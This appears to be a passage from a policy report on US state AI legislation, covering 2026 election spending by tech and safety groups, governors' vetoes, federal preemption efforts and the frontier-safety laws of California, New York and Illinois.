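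KQED's *Across California, Big Tech Spending Led to Election Wins* (2026) found that technology groups had mostly won by backing Democrats in safe Democratic districts. California's primary sends the top two candidates to the general election whatever their party, so a group in these districts can support one Democrat over another without much risk that a Republican will take the seat. When two Democrats compete, voters can't use party to choose between them, so advertising may have more effect than in a contest between the parties. But Jackie Elward, a progressive Democrat backed by unions, won a seat north of San Francisco even though a group funded by two Silicon Valley billionaires spent nearly $4 million supporting a rival Democrat.

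The donors also had aims other than blocking AI laws. Airbnb, Uber and cryptocurrency investors have their own disputes with legislators. Larsen funded a separate group, You Can Push Back, that works mainly on AI regulation and supported a congressional candidate whom the pro-safety side also favored. Not all of Larsen's spending should therefore be counted as opposition to AI rules.

There is little evidence on state races outside California. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reported that Meta was also funding groups to shape AI policy in Texas. *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (Anastasakos, 2026) reported that in October Meta took back $25 million of the $65 million it had set aside for the midterms. The published totals for pro-safety groups cover congressional races, so there is no good estimate of what they spent on state legislative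 races.

### Did the industry's groups do poorly?

After the November elections, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that the AI industry's campaign groups had been ineffective while safety groups "won big." Chow (2026) likewise reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that groups favoring faster AI development had struggled to turn spending into victories. Both were writing about a national election in which Democrats won control of Congress. Hashim's claim is about congressional races and does not cover California's legislature.

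Two networks of super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts, took part in many of these races. Leading the Future, whose largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, supports light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, supports stronger safeguards. The table combines figures from *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) and *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026).

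| Race for Congress | Industry-backed spending | Spending by groups that favor stronger rules | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | $8.1 million against Alex Bores | about $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina Senate | $4.1 to $4.8 million for Darline Graham | – | Graham lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout, in the primary | $612,000 against Buckhout | Buckhout lost |
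| Colorado 8th District | – | $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Evans lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | – | $960,000 for Rhett Marques, in the primary | Marques lost the general election |
| Nebraska Senate | – | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts, in the primary | Ricketts won |

The first half of Hashim's claim holds up reasonably well. Leading the Future spent more in South Carolina than on any other competitive general election, and its candidate lost. Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group allied with the network, backed losing Republicans in Senate races in Iowa, Kansas, Maine and Michigan. Leading the Future spent roughly $10 million in the general election, and many of the candidates it backed won, but most of those winners were in safe seats and would probably have won anyway.

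The second half is less accurate. Public First spent far more on the race of Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's frontier-safety law, than on any other race in the table, and he lost. More than 90% of its spending in these six races supported candidates who lost the primary or the general election. Two populist groups, the Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, had a better record. Gage (2026) reports in *The AI Factions* that all 11 candidates they opposed lost.

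The Democratic wave could explain much of this. Most Republicans backed by either side lost, and a group that opposed Republicans in competitive seats would have done well even if it changed no votes. The industry also had no clear financial advantage. By Gage's count, groups on the industry's side spent $27.9 million on independent expenditures, compared with $44.4 million for safety and populist groups. Stan, using a different tracker, gives a higher overall total of $79 million. Leading the Future started with around $100 million and ended with just over $20 million, so either these counts leave out much of what it spent or it never received all of the $100 million.

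### From winning seats to changing laws

The campaign group Leading the Future helped defeat Bores in his primary but did not gain much on policy, because the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety. The group may still have made other candidates more cautious about regulating AI.

In California, the new members could affect close votes. A bill needs 41 votes to pass the 80-member Assembly. If all nine business-backed Democrats sat there, declined to vote for a bill, and had each replaced someone who would have voted yes, the bill would pass only if it would previously have received at least 50 votes. In practice, some of the nine might vote for AI bills, and some may have replaced members who would have voted no. They could have more influence in committee, where a few votes can stop a bill before it reaches the floor.

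Once these legislators have a voting record, researchers could compare them with other Democrats from similar districts. However, technology groups chose candidates who probably agreed with them already, so if these members vote against AI bills, the money may have helped elect them without changing anyone's mind. Researchers could better estimate the effect of electing these candidates by comparing districts where a technology-backed candidate narrowly won with those where one narrowly lost, but one election in one state provides few such districts.

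Campaign money may also affect legislators whom no group has targeted. Catherine Bracy, TechEquity's founder, told CalMatters that other legislators see a company's "war chest" and worry that it might be spent against them in a future election. Bracy's group favors AI regulation, so this is an opponent's view of the companies. The effect would also be hard to study, because a legislator who doesn't file a bill for fear of an expensive campaign leaves no bill, vote or lobbying report to examine.

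## Do vetoes and federal threats stop state AI laws?

Vetoes stop few AI bills, but veto threats have weakened or stalled several before they reached a governor. Federal threats have had no clear effect on the number of state AI laws. By late November 2026, Congress had not passed a law overriding state AI laws, and no court had struck one down at the Trump administration's request. State legislators introduced more AI bills in the year after President Trump's executive order against state AI laws than in the year before. The order may still have discouraged particular bills, which a national total can't show.

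### Does the governor's party matter?

Parinandi and colleagues found no clear link between the governor's party and the adoption of AI laws from 2017 to 2022. But Denford and colleagues found in the Brookings study of 2025 bills that having a Democratic governor was the condition most strongly associated with bills not failing. They suggest that Democratic governors are more open to regulating AI and protect bills from being voted down.

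Both results can be right, because the Brookings outcome counts a bill as "not failed" if it passed or was still pending. Suppose two states each have ten AI bills and pass one. If eight bills are pending in the first state, four are pending in the second, and the rest have failed, the "not failed" rates are 90 percent and 50 percent. The study's other results fit this reading. The combination of a Democratic governor, a Democratic-leaning electorate and a strong business environment was associated with many pending bills, while a Democratic governor in a Republican-leaning state was associated with bills not passing.

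The legislative calendar is a simpler explanation than protection by the governor. New York, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Michigan all had Democratic governors in 2025, and their legislatures could still act late in the year, so their bills were more likely to be pending when the data ended in October. Governors also have no vote in committee, where most bills fail.

### Vetoes of AI bills

There appears to be no reliable national count of AI vetoes, but the veto rate for all bills allows a rough estimate. According to MultiState's *2026 Legislative Session Dates*, legislators considered 191,600 bills in the 2025–2026 sessions and sent fewer than 19,000 to governors, who vetoed 4.4 percent of those. At that rate, the 145 AI laws enacted in 2025 would imply about seven vetoes. Even if governors had vetoed a fifth of the AI bills they received, vetoes would account for only about 36 of the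 more than 1,060 AI bills that did not become law.

MultiState also concludes that governors veto more when their own party controls the legislature, but its list of the ten states with the highest veto rates suggests the opposite. The list includes four of the 11 states with divided government and six of the 39 under one party's control. Its 7.98 percent veto rate for Colorado also looks wrong. Axios' *Colorado Gov. Jared Polis vetoes bills to regulate tech industry* (2026) counted 12 vetoes and 436 signatures that year, or 2.7 percent of the bills Polis acted on. Still, sharing a party with the governor clearly doesn't protect a bill. In three of the four cases below, a Democratic governor vetoed a Democratic legislature's bill.

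| Bill | Subject | Legislature | Other events |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 7 (2025) | Automated firing and discipline | Democratic | A revised version became law in 2026 |
| California AB 1064 (2025) | Children's use of chatbots | Democratic | Backers began a ballot initiative; a different strict bill became law in 2026 |
| Colorado HB 1286 (2026) | Human drivers in autonomous commercial vehicles | Democratic | Polis had vetoed a similar bill in 2025 |
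| Arizona HB 2592 (2026) | State agencies' use of AI | Republican | Passed with too few votes to override a veto |

Governors have mostly objected that bills were too broad or would hold back innovation. Governor Polis wrote that HB 1286 could keep Colorado from "being on the cutting edge of innovation," the Miami Herald (2026) reported. Governor Youngkin gave a similar reason for vetoing Virginia's comprehensive AI bill in 2025. In 2024, Governor Newsom objected to the scope of California's SB 1047, a frontier-safety bill.

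A bill's breadth also seems to have mattered in Colorado in 2026. Polis signed seven bills regulating technology and vetoed five, and The Sum & Substance's *Seven signings, five vetoes and one clearer pattern* (2026) reports that the narrower ones were more likely to be signed. He vetoed about 42 percent of these bills, compared with roughly 1.6 percent of the others he acted on. But the 12 bills cover social media as well as AI, and reporters tend to pick out contested bills, which are more likely to be vetoed.

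Legislators do not appear to have overridden any AI veto in either year. Arizona's HB 2592 passed the House 32–23 and the Senate 16–11, according to the Arizona House of Representatives' *HB 2592*, but an override needs two-thirds of each chamber, or 40 and 20 votes. Colorado's legislature had already adjourned when Polis vetoed HB 1286. Overrides are common in only a few states. Kentucky's Republican legislators, who need just a simple majority, overrode nearly all of their Democratic governor's vetoes, and those in Kansas overrode about two-thirds. An AI veto would be much less likely to stand in those states.

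### How a veto threat changes a bill

A governor can weaken a bill without vetoing it. Suppose possible laws run from 0 (no law) to 10 (the strictest), most legislators want an 8, and the governor wants a 3. The governor would veto an 8 because it is five points from what they want, while no law is only three points away. The strictest law they would sign is just under 6, which is slightly closer to 3 than no law is. If legislators know this and can't override a veto, they pass a bill at that level. The veto threat has made the law about two points weaker, but this effect doesn't appear in a count of vetoes.

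Vetoes are most likely when legislators misjudge what the governor will accept, or when they would rather lose the bill than weaken it. The second seems to be true of HB 1286, since legislators refused a proposal from Polis's office to require human drivers only in certain vehicles, such as school buses and trucks carrying hazardous materials.

Connecticut's SB 5 shows how a veto threat can shape a law over several years. Governor Lamont threatened to veto the two broader bills that came before it, and those threats probably affected the law more than many vetoes do, although companies were pressing for the same changes.

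Some sponsors began narrowing their plans after earlier defeats. In Bloomberg Government's *State Efforts to Regulate AI Hiring Pivot After Trump Pushback* (2025), Delegate Michelle Maldonado, who sponsored the Virginia bill, suggested focusing on transparency and disclosure. Senator James Maroney of Connecticut expected other Democratic states to do the same or to regulate one industry at a time. TechNet, an industry association, called transparency a more workable approach. Colorado Representative Brianna Titone objected that disclosure does little for people who have no recourse when an AI decision denies them a job or health care.

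### The Senate's 99–1 vote

Congress can override state AI laws, which is called preemption. In 2025, Republican leaders tried to use a budget bill to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill* (2025) reports that, before the final vote, negotiators shortened the proposed moratorium to five years and limited it to states that wanted a share of $500 million in new funding for AI infrastructure and broadband. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* still describes the proposal as a ten-year ban.

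The amendment to remove the moratorium, sponsored by Democrat Maria Cantwell and Republican Marsha Blackburn, passed on July 1. Most Republican governors had written to Congress opposing the moratorium, according to PBS News' *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*.

The vote overstates how united senators were. MeriTalk's *Senate Overwhelmingly Strikes AI Regulation Moratorium From Bill* reported that Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it, and that only Thom Tillis voted to keep it. By then the compromise had collapsed, so voting for the moratorium would have achieved little. Blackburn wanted Congress to pass national rules on children's online safety and privacy before it blocked state laws, so she did not oppose preemption in general.

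### The executive order of December 2025

Trump then tried to discourage state AI laws without Congress. His order of December 11, 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), calls for a "minimally burdensome" national policy and relies mainly on lawsuits and federal funding. It names one state law, Colorado's 2024 act, as an example of excessive regulation.

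| Provision | Due | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws | January 10, 2026 | Attorney general set it up; department joined a suit against Colorado in April |
| Commerce Department list of "onerous" state laws | March 11, 2026 | A funding notice that depends on the list was still missing in late September |
| Notice denying listed states some broadband money | March 11, 2026 | Not released by late September |
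| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) statement on state laws about AI outputs | March 11, 2026 | Draft opened for comment on July 1 |
| Proposal for a national law | No deadline | White House framework released on March 20 |

The order also tells agencies to consider attaching conditions to other discretionary grants. A state might have to refrain from passing a conflicting AI law, or promise not to enforce one while it receives the money.

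The proposal for Congress could not override otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, states' own use of AI or, for the most part, data centers. These exceptions do not formally limit the task force or the funding conditions. However, the White House said it would not target state laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

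An executive order can't override a state law, although Loeb & Loeb's *States Forging Ahead With New AI Laws Despite Federal Opposition* (2026) notes that it can discourage legislators from passing new ones. The FTC's draft describes how existing federal law might override state laws. Federal law bans deceptive business practices. Under the draft's theory, a state that makes a company change an AI system's truthful answers is requiring deception, so the federal ban overrides the state's law. The theory applies only if the state law requires false answers, which a duty to guard against discrimination doesn't necessarily do. The privacy group EPIC also argues that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State* (2026).

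### The order in court and in state budgets

The Colorado case was apparently the Justice Department's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law under the order, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026). The AI company xAI sued on April 9, and the department moved to join the suit about two weeks later. It argued that Colorado's law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. The law required companies to prevent unintended differences in outcomes between groups such as races and sexes, but exempted some efforts to increase diversity. Even if this argument succeeded, it would not threaten most AI laws, because rules on chatbot disclosures or deepfakes raise no similar issue.

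Colorado replaced the law before the court decided whether it was constitutional. The lawsuit can't explain the main features of the new law, because Polis's working group released its draft before xAI sued. The group had also started work before Trump signed the order. Federal pressure may still have helped persuade legislators to accept the draft quickly.

The threat to withhold money has been even harder to assess. Roll Call's *Senators press administration for answers on broadband funds* (2026) reported that delays in general guidance were holding up as much as $21 billion in broadband funds. The delays affect states regardless of their AI laws, so a state gains nothing yet by repealing or rejecting an AI law. A delay can still worry legislators who don't know whether the Commerce Department will put their state on its list.

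### Proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have continued to propose preemption. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would have preempted state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Members of both parties criticized it.

Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower than the executive order. It would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. States could still regulate the businesses that use AI, protect minors and set rules for their own purchases. Most consumer-protection laws would therefore remain in force, though much depends on how courts define a "developer."

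On November 19, Trahan described a different approach, in which the federal law would set a minimum. States could keep laws that protect people more, but the federal law would override weaker ones. Broadband Breakfast points out that someone would have to decide which laws are more protective. This isn't always obvious, for example if a state requires fewer reports but stronger audits than the federal law.

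No federal bill to preempt state AI laws had become law by late November 2026. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, which makes it harder to predict whether one will pass but probably favors wording that leaves stronger state rules in place.

### More bills, but not more laws

State legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, and Republicans also introduced more, Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told ABC News. This suggests that the order did not discourage AI legislation generally. The total rose even though four states held no regular session in 2026, but some of the increase may be bills carried over from 2025, depending on how trackers count them.

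Brennen counted 109 new laws by July 1, 2026, down from 121 a year earlier. But all 50 legislatures met in 2025 and only 46 in 2026, so the average hardly changed, from 2.42 laws per legislature in session to 2.37. Texas, which did not meet in 2026, also passes more AI laws than most states, so its absence probably lowered the total by more than this average accounts for. The comparison shows little sign of a national decline, though the number of laws might have grown without the order.

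Republican states whose legislatures met in 2026 were about as likely as Democratic states to pass an AI law by July, and the two groups were also roughly even in 2025. These comparisons could miss a small change, but they don't suggest that Republicans stopped passing AI laws out of loyalty to the president.

### Which bills might the order have stopped?

The national total of bills filed can rise even if the order deters some of them, because the total includes both subjects the order threatens and subjects it largely leaves alone. Suppose legislators file 100 bills on each kind of subject in 2025, then 120 on the threatened subjects and 150 on the others in 2026. The total rises from 200 to 270, but if bills on both would have grown by half without the order, it prevented 30 bills.

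This comparison, called a difference-in-differences estimate, assumes that the numbers of both kinds of bill would have grown at the same rate without the order. That is doubtful because many of the new laws cover companion chatbots, and reports of harm to children gave legislators separate reasons to act. No published study appears to have made this comparison for the order.

The evidence on threatened subjects is mixed. Colorado and Connecticut both settled for narrower laws in 2026, but comprehensive bills were failing and their sponsors were discussing narrower ones before the order. Federal pressure also began before the order, since the administration had threatened to withhold funds in a July 2025 plan.

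States continued to act on safety rules for AI developers, another subject at risk. *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026) lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts and New York among the most active states on AI "guardrails." CCIA, a technology trade association, favors a national approach and has an interest in emphasizing how much states regulate. All four states have Democratic legislatures, which is consistent with Republican states being deterred, but also with the parties' usual preferences.

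Withdrawn bills would be more direct evidence, but no reliable national count compares 2025 with 2026. Sponsors also withdraw bills for many other reasons, such as a missed deadline, a lack of votes or a companion bill that moved first. Legislators who decided not to file a bill leave no public record of that decision, and interviews mostly reach those who went ahead. Illinois state senator Mary Edly-Allen, for instance, dismissed Trump's threat while discussing a bill that had already passed almost unanimously.

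Apart from federal pressure on individual frontier-safety bills, there is little public evidence that White House officials contacted state legislators about specific AI bills. They may do so privately. A public records request to legislators who dropped their bills might uncover letters, emails or records of calls, which could show why a particular bill stopped.

### Could the threat have hurried states?

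The prospect of preemption can also encourage a state to pass a law. Maldonado told Bloomberg Government that states should legislate and accept the outcome if Congress later overrides them. This is less risky than it sounds, because under the funding conditions a state with a conflicting law might keep a grant by agreeing temporarily not to enforce that law.

The FRONTIER Act's wording could give states more reason to act before Congress does, if courts read its ban on "new" duties as leaving existing laws alone. Trahan's approach would give states less reason to hurry, since they could still pass stronger laws later, but it would favor strict laws over mild ones. Most legislatures had finished their 2026 sessions by the time Obernolte and Trahan released their June draft, so any rush in response to their proposals is more likely to appear in 2027.

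## How have frontier-safety bills fared, state by state?

Three states have enacted frontier-safety laws: California, New York and Illinois. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's first attempt, SB 1047, in 2024, then signed SB 53, a much milder bill by the same sponsor, a year later. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act only after legislators agreed to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53. Illinois went further than either state by requiring yearly outside audits. Similar bills in Utah, Michigan, Massachusetts, Nebraska and Tennessee had not become law by late October 2026. Utah's bill stalled after the White House opposed it in writing.

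### SB 1047 and the 2024 veto

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. In its final form, the bill covered AI models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and over $100 million worth of computing to train, along with expensive modified versions of those models. Before training one, a developer would have needed a written safety plan and a way to shut the model down completely. The bill would also have banned releasing a model if it posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a "critical harm." Such harms included mass casualties and damage of at least $500 million, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier bills by the think tank CSIS. Firms that run large computing clusters would have had to check whether a customer planned to train a covered model.

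Legislators amended SB 1047 ten times. CalMatters' *SB 1047* shows that the August 2024 changes removed a planned state agency, the Frontier Model Division, and replaced a certification under penalty of perjury with an ordinary statement of compliance. They also narrowed the ban on release from models that "can" cause or enable a critical harm to those that "will" cause or materially enable one. But one change made the bill stricter by moving the first outside audits from 2028 to 2026.

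Support shrank as the bill advanced. FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* records a 32–1 Senate vote in May, a 48–16 Assembly vote on August 28, and a 30–9 Senate vote the next day to accept the Assembly's changes. The Assembly's yes votes came from 46 Democrats and two Republicans, Devon Mathis and Marie Waldron. The other 16 Assembly Democrats voted no or did not vote.

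Those missing Democrats left the Assembly's vote for the bill six short of the 54 needed to override the veto. The Senate had passed the bill with at least the 27 votes it needed for an override, but neither chamber voted on one.

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, also supported it. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) opens with a letter from current and former employees of frontier AI companies, who warned of risks as severe as human extinction.

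In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected to how the bill chose which models to regulate. He wrote that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security," because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and so applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system.

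When he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom announced a group of researchers to propose guardrails for later legislation. Fortune (2024) reported that Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist and AI entrepreneur who had vocally opposed the bill, led the group. In a statement from his office, Senator Wiener replied that voluntary commitments from industry are not enforceable and that the veto left developers of extremely powerful AI with no binding restrictions from US policymakers.

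### What SB 53 kept and dropped

Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, and the Senate passed it 37–0 in May. The California Legislature's list of votes shows all ten Republican senators in favor. But Wiener did not add the bill's main duties on developers until July, after the Carnegie Endowment reported a first draft of them. The unanimous vote is therefore poor evidence of how senators felt about frontier safety.

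FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* records that the Senate accepted the final version 29–8, almost the same result as for SB 1047. At least five senators who had voted yes in May voted no on the final version.

Support grew much more in the Assembly, which passed SB 53 by 59–7. Fifty-five Democrats and four Republicans (Diane Dixon, Jeff Gonzalez, Natasha Johnson and Kate Sanchez) voted in favor. Only five Assembly Democrats withheld their votes, compared with 16 the year before. The law firm Fisher Phillips reports the result as 45–7, an early count that the official record later replaced.

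The table compares the two bills, using CalMatters' digest, CSIS's comparison and an analysis of SB 53 by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025).

| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those whose model took over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing to train | Those whose model took over 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue |
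| Harm at issue | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Safety plan | Required before training | Required, and the developer must publish it and follow it |
| Release of a model | Banned if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Allowed, with a public report |
| Full shutdown | Developer must be able to do it | No requirement |
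| Outside audit | Every year | None; developer reports how far outside evaluators took part |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Computing clusters | Must check certain customers | No duties |
| Whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees who handle safety risks |
| Updating who is covered | State agency, with a new board's approval | Legislature, on advice from the Department of Technology |
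| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of the model's computing cost, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation |

The largest difference is that SB 53 requires a large developer to publish and follow its own plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, but doesn't set a level of safety the plan must meet. A company that promises outside testing for bioweapon risks before every release breaks the law if it skips a test, while a competitor that promises only an internal review can legally skip outside testing. This gives companies some reason to promise less, although publication lets employees, customers and journalists compare their plans.

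SB 53's penalties are also much smaller than SB 1047's. The maximum penalty under SB 1047 would have been $10 million for a first violation involving the cheapest model it covered. Under SB 53 the maximum is $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of yearly revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and a far smaller share for the biggest companies.

SB 53 was originally stricter. The committee's analysis lists changes legislators had made by September 2025 "to address opposition concerns." They dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and lowered the maximum penalty, which had been $10 million. They also removed whistleblower protections for contractors and let companies withhold risk assessments of internally used models from the public.

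The advocacy groups Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 53. Labor groups, AI safety groups and Anthropic supported it. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, while CalChamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless legislators made further changes. The committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the last amendments, so opposition to the final text may have been weaker than listed. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Center Forward (2026), a nonprofit policy group.

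### Why did Newsom sign the second bill?

Both bills had the same sponsor and governor, and both passed the legislature comfortably, so their different outcomes must be due mostly to what changed for Newsom. The most likely causes are the second bill's narrower duties, the experts' report, the companies' positions and events after the veto.

Newsom's stated reasons for vetoing SB 1047 don't explain well why he signed SB 53. Like SB 1047, SB 53 selects models by the computing used to train them and ignores whether they are used in high-risk settings. Its revenue threshold makes the main duties apply to even fewer developers. CSIS, using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, counted only three models above 10²⁶ operations in May 2026. Companies seldom publish these figures, so the count may be too low, but the worry about small, dangerous models applies to SB 53 at least as much as to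 SB 1047.

SB 53 meets one part of the objection because it no longer applies "stringent standards" to anything. This suggests Newsom cared more about how much the law required than about how it chose what to regulate.

The experts' report, published in June 2025, clearly influenced SB 53, which the Assembly committee describes as an attempt to carry out the report's recommendations. The governor had asked for a law based on "empirical evidence and science" and could point to the report when signing one, even though, as PYMNTS noted, it did not endorse any particular bill. But legislators removed the audit requirement even though the report also favored having independent experts test models, so the industry got more of what it wanted where its wishes conflicted most directly with the experts' advice.

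Changes in company positions explain less than they seem to. Anthropic supported both bills, though only cautiously in 2024, and groups representing large technology companies still objected to SB 53. Their objections were milder, and several groups asked for amendments instead of rejection. This was probably because the bill's duties were narrower, so the milder opposition isn't a separate cause.

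Later events could have made Newsom keener on some kind of state law. He had written in his veto message that a California-only approach might be warranted, especially if Congress did not act. By September 2025 Congress had not acted, and the Senate had voted down the proposed moratorium on state AI laws. But Newsom still vetoed strict bills on children's chatbots and automated firing that autumn.

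Narrower duties are therefore the best single explanation, and the report probably helped shape them and justify signing the bill. Two bills are too few to show how much the duties and the report each contributed. New York is a partial check, because its governor also demanded a narrower law but had not commissioned a similar report.

### New York's RAISE Act

The New York legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, sponsored in the Assembly by Alex Bores, in June 2025. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* explains that the act originally covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing to train, the same test as in SB 1047. Like SB 1047, it would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks. CSIS found that an earlier version had also required outside audits and protected whistleblowers,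 but that both provisions were later removed.

Hochul signed the act on December 19, 2025, on the condition that legislators amend it. New York governors often do this, through agreed changes called "chapter amendments." In her approval memo, she objected that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity," quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the changes followed pressure from the technology industry, while the sponsors wanted stronger guardrails.

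Hochul signed the RAISE Act amendments on March 27, 2026, replacing much of the act's text with California's. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) calls the result a substantial overhaul, while Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds the core transparency requirements largely intact. Both can be right, because the biggest changes were to who has to comply and what happens if they don't.

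The main duties now apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, as in California. The original test would have fully covered a start-up that raised $1 billion, spent $300 million training a model and earned $50 million a year. That start-up is now exempt from the main duties until its revenue passes that threshold. The amendments also lowered the penalties to at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

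New York kept some stricter provisions. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's 15 days. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write detailed rules, so the law could become more demanding without another vote in the legislature. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

Hochul got roughly the same result by signing a bill conditionally as Newsom got by vetoing one bill and signing another. The main difference is that New York's negotiations took months, while California's took a year. New York was faster partly because Hochul could point to a law California had already passed.

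### Illinois adds outside audits

Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, passed the House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5, according to MeriTalk. Democrats hold 78 of the 118 House seats and 40 of the 59 Senate seats, so at least 32 Republican representatives and 12 Republican senators must have voted for it. No other frontier-safety law has had such clear support from both parties. On the day of the House vote, Governor JB Pritzker announced that he intended to sign the bill (Varona 2026, *Illinois Nears Frontier AI Safety Law With Audit Mandate*), and he signed it in early July 2026.

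Lawyers at Latham & Watkins describe the act as modeled substantially on the California and New York laws. Its main addition is that large developers must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). A compliance audit doesn't test whether a model is safe, so an auditor may simply confirm that a company follows a weak safety plan. But an auditor can catch a company that publishes a strong plan and ignores it, which the public could not easily discover.

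The table compares the three laws as they stood in late 2026, after New York's amendments.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties begin | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 (some in January 2027) |
| Revenue threshold | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days |
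| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Enforced by | Attorney general | Department of Financial Services | Attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

All three laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours when someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In Illinois, the disclosure statement to the state and the whistleblower rules start in 2027, and the safety plans and audits start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The firm argues that the three laws are in practice a national standard, because developers offer the same models everywhere.

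It isn't clear why audits survived in Illinois after failing in California and New York. By 2026, large developers already had to write safety plans for California, so adding an auditor cost less than introducing plans and audits together would have. The delayed start may also have reduced opposition, although California's rejected audits would not have begun until 2030.

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. CSIS credits this with raising the Trump administration's concern about frontier AI. The Illinois House voted the following month, and its legislators may have become more concerned too, but the timing alone isn't enough to show that. The governor's readiness to sign is a simpler explanation, since legislators didn't have to bargain under the threat of a veto.

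### Bills that stalled

Frontier bills are a small part of AI legislation. Bills on frontier or other "foundation" models, the general-purpose models on which companies build products, made up 2.9 percent of the bills that Gluck and colleagues charted for 2025, or about six or seven bills. The most detailed list for the following year is the *US State AI Governance Legislation Tracker 2026* (2026) from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. On March 3, 2026, it listed 13 active proposals in ten states with provisions specific to frontier, foundation or general-purpose models, counting companion bills once.

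Several of those 13 are not mainly frontier-safety bills. New York's A 768 and Vermont's H 341 also regulate automated decisions, and Connecticut's SB 5, which later became law, mostly covers other subjects. Virginia's companion bills, HB 713 and SB 365, are harder to classify because IAPP records only one kind of duty in them. The other nine proposals are described below, based mainly on CSIS and on Botero and Zweifel-Keegan's *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session*.

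| Bill | Distinctive provisions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Utah HB 286 | Child-protection plans | Committee approved it unanimously; died on the House floor in March 2026 |
| Michigan HB 4668 | Outside audits; covers some cheaper models | Far from final approval in June 2026 |
| Massachusetts S 2630 | Reproduces California's text | At an early stage in June 2026 |
| Nebraska LB 1083 | Child-protection plans | Not law by October 2026 |
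| Tennessee HB 1898 | Child-protection plans | Not law by October 2026 |
| Illinois SB 3261 / HB 4705 | Child-protection plans and outside audits | SB 315 passed instead |
| Illinois SB 3312 | Keeps incident reports out of public records | SB 315 passed instead |
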